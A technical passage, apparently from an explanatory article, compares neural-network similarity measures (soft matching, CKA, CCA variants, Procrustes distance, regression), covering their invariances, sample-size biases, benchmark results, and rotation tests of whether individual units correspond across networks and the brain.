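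For soft matching, PythonOT's *Quick start guide* gives the network simplex as its method, which moves from one sparse plan to a better one until no exchange helps. According to PythonOT's *Source code for ot.lp._network_simplex*, empty lists stand for uniform weights, which soft matching needs. By default, the solver stops after 100,000 iterations even if it has not found the best plan. For wide layers, it is worth raising this limit (`numItermax`) and checking that the solver converged. For layers of equal size, SciPy's solver gives the same score without the risk of stopping early.

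Sources differ on how long the exact solution takes. Khosla and Williams give the running time as $O(n^3\log n)$ for two layers of $n$ units, while the library's own guide says $O(n^3)$. *Numerical Methods for Large-Scale Optimal Transport* also gives about $n^3$ for the network simplex, and cites a bound of about $n^{5/2}$ for interior-point methods, which are a different family of solvers. *A Network Simplex Framework For Discrete Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) gives a much worse bound for the original network simplex, in which time can grow as $n^5$ multiplied by the total weight and the largest cost. Only more advanced versions that rescale the costs reduce this to $n^3$ with logarithmic factors. The cubic figure is therefore best treated as a rule of thumb, under which doubling the width of both layers makes the matching about eight times slower.

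*An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) finds variants of the network simplex and shortest-path methods such as Jonker–Volgenant often preferable to extensions of the Hungarian algorithm. It also describes an entropic approximation, which adds a term that favors spreading the weight over many pairs. The converged plan still satisfies the row and column conditions, so its average correlation may be lower than the exact score but never higher. Comparisons between networks should all use the same strength of approximation.

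Memory may limit exact soft matching before running time does. For two layers of 4,096 neurons, $C$ has about 17 million entries and takes 134 megabytes in the 64-bit format that PythonOT requires. For two sparse autoencoders with 65,536 latents each, it takes 34 gigabytes, and the solver also needs memory for the plan. Semi-matching can process $C$ a few rows at a time and keep only the maxima, so it remains feasible at sizes where exact soft matching is not.

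## Comparing geometry: CCA, SVCCA, CKA, Procrustes distance and regression

Matching gives networks a and b a score of 0.71, although b's activity is only a's activity rotated by 45 degrees and scaled up. A researcher who considers the neuron axes arbitrary would want a measure that treats the two as identical. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), centered kernel alignment (CKA), Procrustes distance and linear regression all do so. They can still give very different results for other pairs of networks, mostly because they weight strong and weak directions of activity differently.

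### One matrix, several summaries

All four can be computed from the same table,

$$S = Y_a^\top Y_b$$

which is the cross-covariance matrix up to a constant factor. The columns are centered, as before, but they keep their own lengths. Strongly active units therefore have larger entries in $S$ than in the cross-correlation matrix $C$.

Any matrix $S$ can be written as $S = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have orthonormal columns and $\Sigma$ is diagonal. The diagonal entries $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0$ are the singular values of $S$. Rotating network a replaces $Y_a$ with $Y_aQ$ and $S$ with $Q^\top S$, which changes $U$ but leaves every $\sigma_i$ unchanged. Rotating either network therefore doesn't change a score computed from the singular values alone.

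The scores differ in what happens to $S$ first and in how they add up the singular values.

| Score | Matrix | What it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | $S$ | squared singular values, which is the same as all squared entries |
| Procrustes distance | $S$ | singular values |
| CCA | $S$ with both networks whitened | singular values, or their squares |
| Linear regression | $S$ with the predicting network whitened | squared singular values |
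| One-to-one matching | $C$ | one entry per unit |

Whitening replaces the columns of a network's activation matrix $Y_a$ with those of $Q_a = Y_a(Y_a^\top Y_a)^{-1/2}$, which are uncorrelated, have unit length and span the same space. It keeps the directions in which the activity varies but discards how much it varies along each.

### Linear CKA and representational similarity analysis

Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA for neural networks in 2019. Its linear version is

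$$\mathrm{CKA}(Y_a,Y_b)=\frac{\|Y_a^\top Y_b\|_F^2}{\|Y_a^\top Y_a\|_F\,\|Y_b^\top Y_b\|_F}$$

and ranges from 0 to 1. The formula looks like a comparison of units, but it is equally a comparison of inputs. Let $K_a = Y_aY_a^\top$ be the table of dot products between every pair of inputs in network a. Then $\|Y_a^\top Y_b\|_F^2$ equals $\mathrm{tr}(K_aK_b)$, the sum of the entrywise products of $K_a$ and $K_b$. CKA is thus the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each treated as one long vector.

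For the four pictures (red disc, red square, blue disc, blue square), the tables for network a and for its remix c, with neurons a1 and a1 + a2, are

$$K_a=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0&-2\\0&2&-2&0\\0&-2&2&0\\-2&0&0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_c=\begin{pmatrix}5&-1&1&-5\\-1&1&-1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\-5&1&-1&5\end{pmatrix}$$

Network b's table is twice $K_a$, so CKA between a and b is 1. Between a and c, it is 48/√(32 × 112), or about 0.80. Both forms of the calculation give the same number, so one can use the units-by-units tables when inputs outnumber units and the inputs-by-inputs tables otherwise.

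CKA can also use other kernels, which are functions that measure the similarity between two inputs. The RBF kernel, $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, decreases with distance, and a small bandwidth $\sigma$ makes the score depend mostly on which inputs are close neighbors. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ as a fraction of the median distance between inputs and found that linear and RBF kernels usually gave similar results. Statisticians have used linear CKA since 1976 under the name RV coefficient.

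Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists introduced in 2008, also compares tables of input pairs. Liu and colleagues compute it as the Pearson correlation between the entries above the diagonal of $K_a$ and those of $K_c$. This correlation omits each input's similarity to itself and subtracts the average entry, so the same two tables give 0.71 instead of 0.80. Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of inputs grows, linear CKA and RSA approach the same value if the networks are linear mixtures of uncorrelated features. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) mentions a similar equivalence, under certain conditions, between linear CKA and a whitened version of RSA.

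RSA values from different papers may not be comparable, because RSA allows many measures of dissimilarity. A common choice is one minus the correlation between two inputs' activity patterns. The correlation subtracts each input's mean over the units, and rotating activity space changes that mean, so this version of RSA isn't rotation-invariant.

### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance is what remains between two networks after the best rotation or reflection. With each matrix centered and divided by its Frobenius norm, and with equal numbers of units,

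$$d_{\text{Proc}}(a,b)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|Y_a-Y_bQ\|_F$$

Procrustes distance minimizes over all orthogonal transformations, which include the permutations used in one-to-one matching, so it can never exceed the one-to-one matching distance computed on the same matrices.

Expanding the square gives $\|Y_a\|_F^2+\|Y_b\|_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Y_a^\top Y_bQ)$, so the task is to maximize the last trace. Substituting $S=U\Sigma V^\top$ turns it into $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma\,V^\top QU)$. For equal sizes, $V^\top QU$ is orthogonal and its diagonal entries can't exceed 1, so the maximum is the sum of the singular values, reached at $Q=VU^\top$. Hence

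$$d_{\text{Proc}}^2=\|Y_a\|_F^2+\|Y_b\|_F^2-2\sum_i\sigma_i$$

Khosla and Williams recommend this second form as the definition because it also covers networks of unequal size. It gives the same result as adding silent units to the smaller network.

Like the soft-matching distance, Procrustes distance satisfies the triangle inequality, as Williams and colleagues showed in 2021. The quantity 1 − CKA does not, but the angle $\arccos(\mathrm{CKA})$ does, because CKA is a cosine. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) uses the name "orthogonal Procrustes distance" for $d_{\text{Proc}}^2$, which ranges from 0 to 2 and can violate the triangle inequality. A reader who finds a Procrustes value in a paper should check whether it is squared.

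### CCA and its two repairs

CCA finds a weighted sum of a's units and a weighted sum of b's units that correlate as strongly as possible. That correlation is $\rho_1$. It then finds a second pair of sums, each uncorrelated with the first sum in its own network, and continues until the smaller network has no directions left. The correlations $\rho_i$ are the singular values of $Q_a^\top Q_b$, the whitened version of $S$. Researchers report either their mean or the mean of their squares, with $N_a\le N_b$:

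$$\bar\rho_{\text{CCA}}=\frac{1}{N_a}\sum_i\rho_i,\qquad R^2_{\text{CCA}}=\frac{1}{N_a}\sum_i\rho_i^2$$

Kornblith and colleagues rewrote the second formula in a way that shows how CCA and CKA are related. Let $u_i$ be the unit-length activity of network a along its $i$-th principal component (its directions of activity, ordered by variance), let $\lambda_i$ be the size of that component's variance, and let $u'_j$ and $\lambda'_j$ be the same for network b. Then

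$$R^2_{\text{CCA}}=\frac{1}{N_a}\sum_{i,j}(u_i^\top u'_j)^2,\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\lambda'_j\,(u_i^\top u'_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j'^2}}$$

CCA gives every component the same weight, including those that are mostly noise. CKA weights the overlap between a component of one network and a component of the other by the product of their variances. If a component has ten times the standard deviation of another in both networks, its variance is 100 times as large in each, and it counts 10,000 times as much.

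Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017, removes low-variance components before running CCA. It usually keeps enough principal components of each network to explain 99% of the variance, then averages the canonical correlations between the two sets. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, keeping only the first 25 SVCCA directions in a layer of 512 neurons gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. Keeping 100 neurons could not match the accuracy of the first 20 directions, which suggests that each direction was spread over at least five neurons on average.

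Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), from Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), keeps every component but weights its correlation:

$$\rho_{\text{PW}}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|h_i^\top x_j|$$

Here $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum in network a, scaled to unit length, and $x_j$ is the column for unit $j$ of a. A canonical correlation gets more weight if it involves a direction that a's units use heavily. The absolute values depend on a's neuron axes, so rotating a can change PWCCA but not the other scores in the CCA family.

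### Linear regression

Regression measures how well weighted sums of b's units reproduce each unit of a:

$$R^2(b\to a)=1-\frac{\min_B\|Y_a-Y_bB\|_F^2}{\|Y_a\|_F^2}=\frac{\|Q_b^\top Y_a\|_F^2}{\|Y_a\|_F^2}$$

Regression whitens only b, the predicting network. High-variance directions in a therefore count for more, but a low-variance direction in b is as useful for prediction as a high-variance one. Like semi-matching, the score can change when the two networks swap roles. Adding units to b can never lower it on the inputs used for fitting. Kornblith and colleagues also show that squaring both the dot products and the correlations in the PWCCA formula turns it into this $R^2$.

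A ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, connects CCA, regression and linear CKA. It multiplies the weight of a component with variance $\lambda$ by $\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty. With suitable normalization, applying no penalty to either network gives CCA, applying an infinite penalty to a alone gives regression from b to a, and applying infinite penalties to both gives linear CKA. Intermediate penalties give a continuum of scores, but Kornblith and colleagues argue against using them for exploration, because the choice of penalties changes what "similar" means.

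### What each score ignores

The table shows which changes to a network leave each score the same. The matching scores use signed correlations, and "rescaling" means multiplying one unit by a positive constant. Regression predicts a from b, and PWCCA takes its weights from a.

| Score | Reordering | Rescaling one unit | Rotation | Any invertible map | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-matching | yes | yes | no | no | no |
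| One-to-one and soft matching | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Linear CKA | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| RSA with dot products | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Procrustes distance | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| PWCCA | yes | in b only | in b only | in b only | no |
| Linear regression | yes | in b only | yes | in b only | no |
| SVCCA | yes | if the same components survive the cut | yes | if the same components survive the cut | yes |
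| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The condition for SVCCA matters in practice. Raghu and colleagues compared layers with the batch-normalization layers that follow them, which only shift and rescale each unit. The similarity was slightly below 1 because rescaling changed which directions made up 99% of the variance.

Two worked examples show how far the scores can diverge. Take two uncorrelated columns of unit length, $e_1$ and $e_2$, as one network, and rotate it by 45 degrees to get the other. (Using columns of unit variance instead would change none of the scores.) The cross-covariance matrix is

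$$S=\begin{pmatrix}0.71&-0.71\\0.71&0.71\end{pmatrix}$$

Its squared entries add up to 2. Its two singular values are both 1, so they also add up to 2. The denominator of CKA is √2 × √2 = 2, so CKA is 1. The columns are already uncorrelated and of unit length, so whitening changes nothing and both canonical correlations are also 1. One-to-one matching can use only two of the four entries, and its best average is 0.71.

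In the second example, the networks share a strong direction and differ in a weak one. Let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ be uncorrelated columns of unit length, and let

$$Y_p=(10e_1,\;e_2),\qquad Y_q=(10e_1,\;e_3),\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

CKA is 100²/(100² + 1), or 0.9999. CCA whitens the activations, which rescales the variance of 100 to 1, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, and their mean is 0.5. The shared direction holds 100/101, or 99.01%, of the variance in each network, so SVCCA with a 99% variance threshold drops $e_2$ and $e_3$ and gives 1.

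| Score | Rotated pair | p and q | a and its remix c |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.80 |
| Procrustes distance (0 = identical) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Regression $R^2$ | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| PWCCA | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the strong direction in p and q had a length of 9 instead of 10, it would hold only 98.8% of the variance. SVCCA would then keep both components and its score would fall from 1 to 0.5, while CKA would change only in the fourth decimal place. An SVCCA score should always come with the number of components kept in each network.

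Whether p and q are similar has no general answer, because the weak direction might be noise or might carry the one distinction that a later layer depends on.

### Too few inputs

As in the four-picture example, $M-1$ linearly independent units can reproduce any centered column over $M$ inputs. If both networks are that wide, every canonical correlation is 1, even if one network is random noise. Regression on the same inputs also gives an $R^2$ of 1.

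The problem starts well before that point. Two layers with 512 independent units each, compared on 1,000 inputs, together have 1,024 directions in a 999-dimensional space, so at least 25 canonical correlations are exactly 1. For unrelated noise, $R^2_{\text{CCA}}$ and regression $R^2$ both average $N_b/(M-1)$, which is about 0.51 here. Fitting the weights on some inputs and scoring them on others removes this inflation from regression.

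CKA doesn't become meaningless when units outnumber inputs, but it is biased upward. For two networks of $N$ units whose activity is independent Gaussian noise, it comes to roughly

$$\frac{N}{N+M}$$

With 1,000 units, this gives 0.91 for 100 inputs and 0.09 for 10,000. The value is higher for fewer inputs because a few points in a space with many dimensions are all about equally far apart. Both tables $K$ then have large, nearly equal diagonal entries and small entries elsewhere, so they look alike. Real activity usually has most of its variance in a few directions, so it behaves like noise in fewer dimensions and the bias is smaller.

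Removing the diagonals corrects for most of this. The numerator of CKA is a version of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence, and Song and colleagues published an unbiased estimator of it in 2007. With $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ standing for the two tables after their diagonals are set to zero, and $\mathbf 1$ for a column of ones,

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u=\frac{1}{M(M-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(M-1)(M-2)}-\frac{2\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1}{M-2}\right]$$

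Debiased CKA uses this estimator for the numerator and for both terms of the denominator. Unrelated networks then score about 0, and sometimes slightly below.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) argues for using debiased CKA to compare networks with brains, because brain recordings typically have many more units than inputs. It notes that publications kept using the biased version after 2019, and it recommends controls with random and shuffled data because part of the biased score reflects general structure in neural data.

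*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) offers evidence on how many inputs CKA needs. It recomputed CKA between vision models on 500 random subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, or ten per class. RBF CKA with a narrow bandwidth (0.2) still varied slightly more at 30,000, which makes sense because it depends on close neighbors. These figures are only a starting point, since other models and images may need different numbers.

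Adding inputs doesn't make up for having too few units. This problem mainly affects neuroscientists, who can record only a sample of a brain area's neurons. According to *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026), this sampling distorts both SVCCA and CKA in predictable ways.

### Two tests with a known answer

Kornblith and colleagues tested the scores on ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. Each layer of one copy seemingly should be most similar to the layer in the same position in another copy, so they counted how often this was true under each score. They left out the output layer, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

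They repeated the test on the encoders of ten transformer translation models, using 75,804 tokens as input. Each encoder had 12 sublayers of equal width. The results depended on where in a sublayer they recorded the activity, and the results for two of the four recording points appear below.

| Score | Convolutional network | Transformer, after attention or feed-forward step | Transformer, after residual connection |
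|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 94.9% | 90.9% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% | 89.5% | 75.9% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 96.1% | 87.0% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 76.0% | 36.9% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1% | 89.1% | 98.1% |

The results in the first column did much to make CKA the standard measure, and the 2025 survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* still lists it among the most widely used. The transformer columns matter as much, and there CCA identified layers better than linear CKA at both recording points. CCA probably failed on convolutional networks partly because their layers differ in width, and a wider layer can score higher by chance. That failure is not good evidence that CCA fails on equal-width layers with plenty of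 inputs.

Ding and colleagues pointed out that a good score must also detect differences that matter. They took the last layer of BERT, a language model with 768 neurons per layer, and deleted its principal components one at a time, weakest first. At each step, they measured the distance between the original layer and what was left. They called the damage detectable once this distance exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. To see whether the damage mattered, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to recognize a sentence's sentiment from the remaining activity. The probe's accuracy was 80% on the intact layer, where chance was 50%.

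| Score | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA's weighting by variance explains its result, as in the example of p and q. PWCCA detected the damage earliest but did badly on a companion test with five pairs of BERT models. It rated the seventh layers of two models with different seeds as further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of its own model. CKA distinguished the other model's seventh layer from layers 4 and 10 of the same model, and Procrustes distance distinguished layers four or five apart.

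Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with correlations. For each set of models, they took the most accurate one as a reference. Across the other models, they computed the rank correlation between distance from the reference and how much less accurate each model was than the reference.

| What differed between the models | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
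| Seed and layer | probe for matching questions with answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted components | sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | sentences that defeat word-overlap shortcuts | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentences that test number reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance was never far behind the best score, which Ding and colleagues suggest is because of how it weights principal components. When two networks have the same principal components but different amounts of variance along them, CCA always gives a distance of zero. The squared Procrustes distance in this case is the sum of the squared differences between the singular values, so components with moderate variance still affect it. CKA depends on products of squared singular values, so it mostly reflects the largest ones.

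The third row suggests that a good score should not always ignore differences between random seeds. The fine-tuned models did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the difficult ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three scores partly reflected this difference, even though they were computed only from activity on ordinary sentences. But such predictions are unreliable, since no score did much better than chance in the last row. On images, the correlations with accuracy on corrupted pictures were also low, at 0.06 for Procrustes distance and 0.04 for CKA.

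### Outliers and deliberate manipulation

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, asked what happens to linear CKA if one takes a copy of a layer and shifts some of the inputs by a distance $c$ in a single direction. Let $\rho$ be the share of inputs left in place, at most one half, and $S$ the set of those inputs. (Here $\rho$ and $S$ no longer stand for a correlation and the cross-covariance matrix.) As $c$ grows, CKA between the layer and its altered copy approaches

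$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\mathrm{mean}_{x\in S}\,x\|^2}{\mathrm{mean}_x\,\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

where $D=(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$ is the participation ratio, a count of how many directions share the variance.

After centering, shifting one input is equivalent to shifting all the others in the opposite direction, so the formula also covers a single outlier. If there are 10,000 inputs, the outlier starts at a typical distance from the mean, and 25 directions share the variance equally, then CKA approaches about 5/10,000, or 0.0005, as the outlier moves farther away, even though the two layers agree on the other 9,999 inputs. But if the outlier moves in a direction in which the other inputs don't vary, it must go about 45 times the typical distance even to lower CKA to 0.7.

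A much smaller shift can lower CKA if it moves a whole group of inputs. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two neighboring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. CKA between the original and shifted data quickly fell below 0.2, though the points within each cube kept their relative positions. They also shifted the activations for one class in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA fell to nearly 0, but a single linear classifier remained over 90% accurate on both the original and shifted activations.

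An outlier that two networks share can instead raise CKA. Nguyen and colleagues found in 2022 that a few dominant inputs caused the blocks of highly similar layers that CKA had shown in very wide and deep networks. A quick check is to recompute CKA without the few inputs that have the largest activity.

Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce CKA values they chose. They started from a CIFAR-10 network with 85.9% accuracy and trained it to match a target table of CKA values between layers, while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. They could make all the layers look similar under CKA (85.5% accuracy) or all dissimilar (85.4%), or make the table form a picture of a Christmas tree. In a network with artificially similar layers, training had moved part of one class far away from everything else, much as in their theorem.

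Ordinary training doesn't aim at a CKA value, so this mostly matters for networks of unknown origin. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit CKA and that many applications may never encounter the transformations they studied. However, another of their findings is a problem for routine use. The early layers of a normally trained network had high CKA with those of an untrained network and of one trained on random labels, although the filters looked very different and were not equally useful. High CKA in early layers may therefore reflect the images and the architecture more than anything the networks learned.

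### Later benchmarks

More recent tests cover many more models and measures but have not identified a best measure. The ReSi benchmark, from Klabunde and colleagues, uses two kinds of test. One checks whether networks with more similar activity also have more similar accuracy or outputs, much as Ding and colleagues did. The other uses groups of networks that were deliberately trained in different ways, and checks whether a measure rates networks as more alike within a group than across groups. This second kind assumes that the difference in training affected the layer being compared, but not that outputs reveal internal similarity.

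*From Layers to Networks* (2026) tested its own similarity measures and 24 existing ones on the ReSi benchmark. ReSi covers 14 architectures, each trained with ten seeds, and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. The paper describes the measures' performance as "very task-dependent". Wu and colleagues found that geometry scores separate model families better than regression, but that ranking may therefore not hold on other tasks.

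Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and relating each result to the kind of similarity its measure captures. For geometry, linear CKA and Procrustes distance are useful together because they are invariant to the same transformations and differ mainly in how heavily they weight the strongest directions. If CKA is high and Procrustes distance is large, the networks probably share their strongest directions and differ in moderately strong ones. CCA or held-out regression can then test whether the weaker directions are present in both networks at different strengths or missing from one.

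## Testing whether individual units matter by rotating one network

Two separately trained networks might arrange their inputs in the same way and also have the same responses on individual neurons, or they might share only the arrangement. Khosla and Williams call the first possibility the convergent basis hypothesis and the second the arbitrary basis hypothesis. A single matching score can't distinguish them, because a soft-matching score of 0.4 might mean that the neurons partly correspond, but any other set of axes in the same two activity spaces might have given the same score. One can test this by rotating the axes of one network, keeping everything else the same, and computing the score again.

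### The procedure

Khosla and Williams draw a random rotation $Q$, with all rotations of the $N$-dimensional activity space equally likely, and apply it to network a by degrees. The intermediate rotations are fractional powers of $Q$:

$$Q^{\alpha}=\exp(\alpha\log Q),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

Here exp and log are the matrix exponential and logarithm. At $\alpha=0$ there is no rotation, at $\alpha=1$ the rotation is complete, and $Q^{0.5}$ is the rotation that gives $Q$ when applied twice. The score $s_{\text{soft}}(Y_aQ^{\alpha},Y_b)$ is computed at each step. If the score falls steadily as $\alpha$ grows, a's own axes match b's units better than other axes do. If it stays flat, a's axes match b's units no better than other axes.

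CKA, Procrustes distance and other rotation-invariant scores can't show whether individual units matter, because these scores stay the same under rotation either way. They are still useful for checking the code, because a change in CKA larger than rounding error means the rotation is wrong.

In a small example, two identical networks each have two uncorrelated units of equal length. Rotating one network by an angle $\theta$ gives each unit a correlation of $\cos\theta$ with its rotated version. The soft-matching score falls from 1 to 0.87 at 30 degrees, 0.71 at 45 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees.

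In a wide layer, a random rotation turns different planes by different angles, spread almost evenly between 0 and 180 degrees, and $Q^{\alpha}$ multiplies each angle by $\alpha$. If the two networks are identical and their units are whitened (uncorrelated, with equal variance), the correlation between a unit and its rotated self is about $\sin(\pi\alpha)/(\pi\alpha)$. This is 0.90 at $\alpha=0.25$, 0.64 at 0.5 and 0.30 at 0.75, so a curve that has barely changed by $\alpha=0.25$ is not evidence against shared axes.

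Rotation changes the lengths of the columns, so they need rescaling at every step for the score to be an average correlation again. $Q$ must be a rotation, with determinant 1, because an orthogonal matrix that includes a reflection has no real logarithm and its fractional powers are complex. Reflections do no harm if only the endpoint is needed. SciPy's `special_ortho_group` draws suitable rotation matrices. The test is worth repeating with several draws of $Q$.

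### How low the score can fall

Even after a full random rotation, the score doesn't reach 0, because matching picks the best of many chance correlations. Take two identical networks with 512 whitened units. Once one of them has been rotated, the cross-correlation matrix $C$ is itself a random rotation matrix. The squares in each row add up to 1, so a typical entry is about $1/\sqrt{512}=0.044$ in size, and the entries behave much like draws from a normal distribution. The largest of 512 standard normal draws is 3.04 on average, so the best partner of a unit has a correlation of about

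$$\frac{3.04}{\sqrt{512}}\approx 0.13$$

This is the semi-matching floor. Soft matching scores slightly lower because it limits how much units can share a partner. The floor is higher for narrower layers, at nearly 0.3 for 64 units.

In real layers, most of the variance usually lies in a few directions. Randomly chosen axes then all mix the same strong directions, which makes chance correlations larger. If 50 directions shared all the variance equally, the floor for 512 units would be about 0.4. The baseline should therefore be the rotated score on the actual data, and the formula only explains why that score isn't zero.

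### Results in image classifiers

Khosla and Williams first show the effect of a random rotation on the 64 first-layer filters of AlexNet, an early convolutional image classifier. Many of the original filters are recognizable edge detectors, but after the rotation, hardly any trace of edge detection remains in the individual filters. CKA and CCA would still score the original and rotated sets as equivalent.

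They then applied the fractional rotations to activity from two convolutional architectures, ResNet20 and VGG16. Two ResNet20 copies trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights matched best on their original axes, and the score fell gradually as the rotation increased, in both an early and a late layer. The same happened between ResNet20 and VGG16, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten.

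This was a small set of networks. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) applied a full random rotation, the endpoint of the test, to every convolutional layer of four architectures. They compared two copies of each architecture, so the layers had equal widths and one-to-one matching was enough. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest layer.

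| Network | Original axes, ImageNet | Rotated axes, ImageNet | Change, ImageNet | Change, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 | 10% to 202% | 6% to 51% |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 3% to 181% | −3% to 35% |
| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 | 22% to 81% | 6% to 64% |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 | 42% to 90% | 2% to 35% |

The percentages are apparently relative to the rotated score, because a positive score can't lose 202% of itself and stay positive. If so, the original score in the most affected ResNet18 layer was about three times the rotated score, so rotation removed about two-thirds of it. Rotation often lowers the score, but the −3% means that it raised the score in at least one ResNet50 layer. The size of the effect also varies a great deal between layers of the same network. In a ResNet50 trained without labels,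 rotation lowered the mean score by 15%.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared the matching score with a Procrustes score and a linear regression score, both expressed as correlations. All three declined with depth. Regression scored only slightly higher than Procrustes, while one-to-one matching scored clearly lower than both. So the copies share much of their geometry, but matching single neurons captures only part of it. Untrained copies already share some geometry, but training raised the mean Procrustes score by 145% in the first half of the network and by 494% in the second half.

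Two further experiments measured the Procrustes score during training and on unfamiliar images. Most of the final similarity appeared within the first epoch (one pass through the training images), long before accuracy leveled off. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to shared input statistics and architecture more than to the final learned solution. On 17 altered image sets, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy pictures, early layers stayed about as similar as before, while later layers diverged, most of all on the sets where accuracy was lowest. But Procrustes ignores the choice of axes, so neither experiment shows when neurons begin to correspond or whether they still correspond on unfamiliar images. Repeating the rotation test at each epoch and on each image set would answer both questions.

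In *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) examined whether the drop comes only from the many neurons that match badly anyway. They repeated the test on two ResNet18 copies trained on ImageNet, using partial soft matching, which can leave out poorly matched units. Rotation lowered the score in every convolutional layer and at every share of matched weight they tried, including among the best-matched units. This is expected if the networks share axes, since rotation can lower the scores of well-matched units the most. They also generated the image that most strongly activates each unit, and these images were nearly identical for pairs from the top 10% of matches and clearly different for pairs from the bottom 10%.

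### Comparing vision models with the brain

Neuroscientists often judge a vision model by linear predictivity, which is how well a linear regression on the model's units predicts the response at each place in the brain. Khosla and Williams suspected that this measure was too permissive to distinguish between models. They used brain scans of four people who had each seen the same 1,000 photographs three times. The scans measure responses in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a very large number of neurons. The voxels came from three high-level visual pathways: the ventral stream, which neuroscientists associate with recognizing objects, and the lateral and dorsal streams, which they associate more with actions and social perception.

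The four models were the convolutional networks AlexNet and ResNet50, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and a hybrid that feeds ResNet50 features into a transformer, all trained to classify objects in ImageNet. Linear predictivity used a ridge regression from the last layer before the output, fitted on 70% of the images, tuned on 10% and tested on 20%. It gave similar scores across the models and across the streams. But under soft matching, the convolutional networks matched the ventral stream better than the transformers did, and all four models matched the ventral stream better than they matched the other two streams.

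A score can separate models without ranking them correctly. Khosla and Williams point out that the ranking agrees with intuitions about these models and brain areas, but there was no independent measure of which model is really more like the brain. Differences in sign and width might also explain part of the gap. The last hidden layer of these convolutional networks is never negative, while a transformer's units can take either sign, and signed soft matching penalizes a unit that follows a voxel with its sign reversed. The layers also differ in width. Rotating each model and comparing the drops would be more convincing, because the rotated score would already reflect differences in geometry and width that have nothing to do with single units.

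The 2025 study by Kapoor and colleagues gives some reason to hold models to such a strict standard. When it compared visual areas between people, soft matching scored almost as high as Procrustes. Individual voxels thus seem to correspond well between people, at least at the coarse scale of a brain scan.

### Why would networks share axes?

Khosla and Williams, like Elhage and colleagues, point to nonlinearities that act on each neuron separately. Rotating the activity before a ReLU and rotating it back afterwards gives a different result from applying the ReLU alone, so the next layer's weights can't simply undo the rotation.

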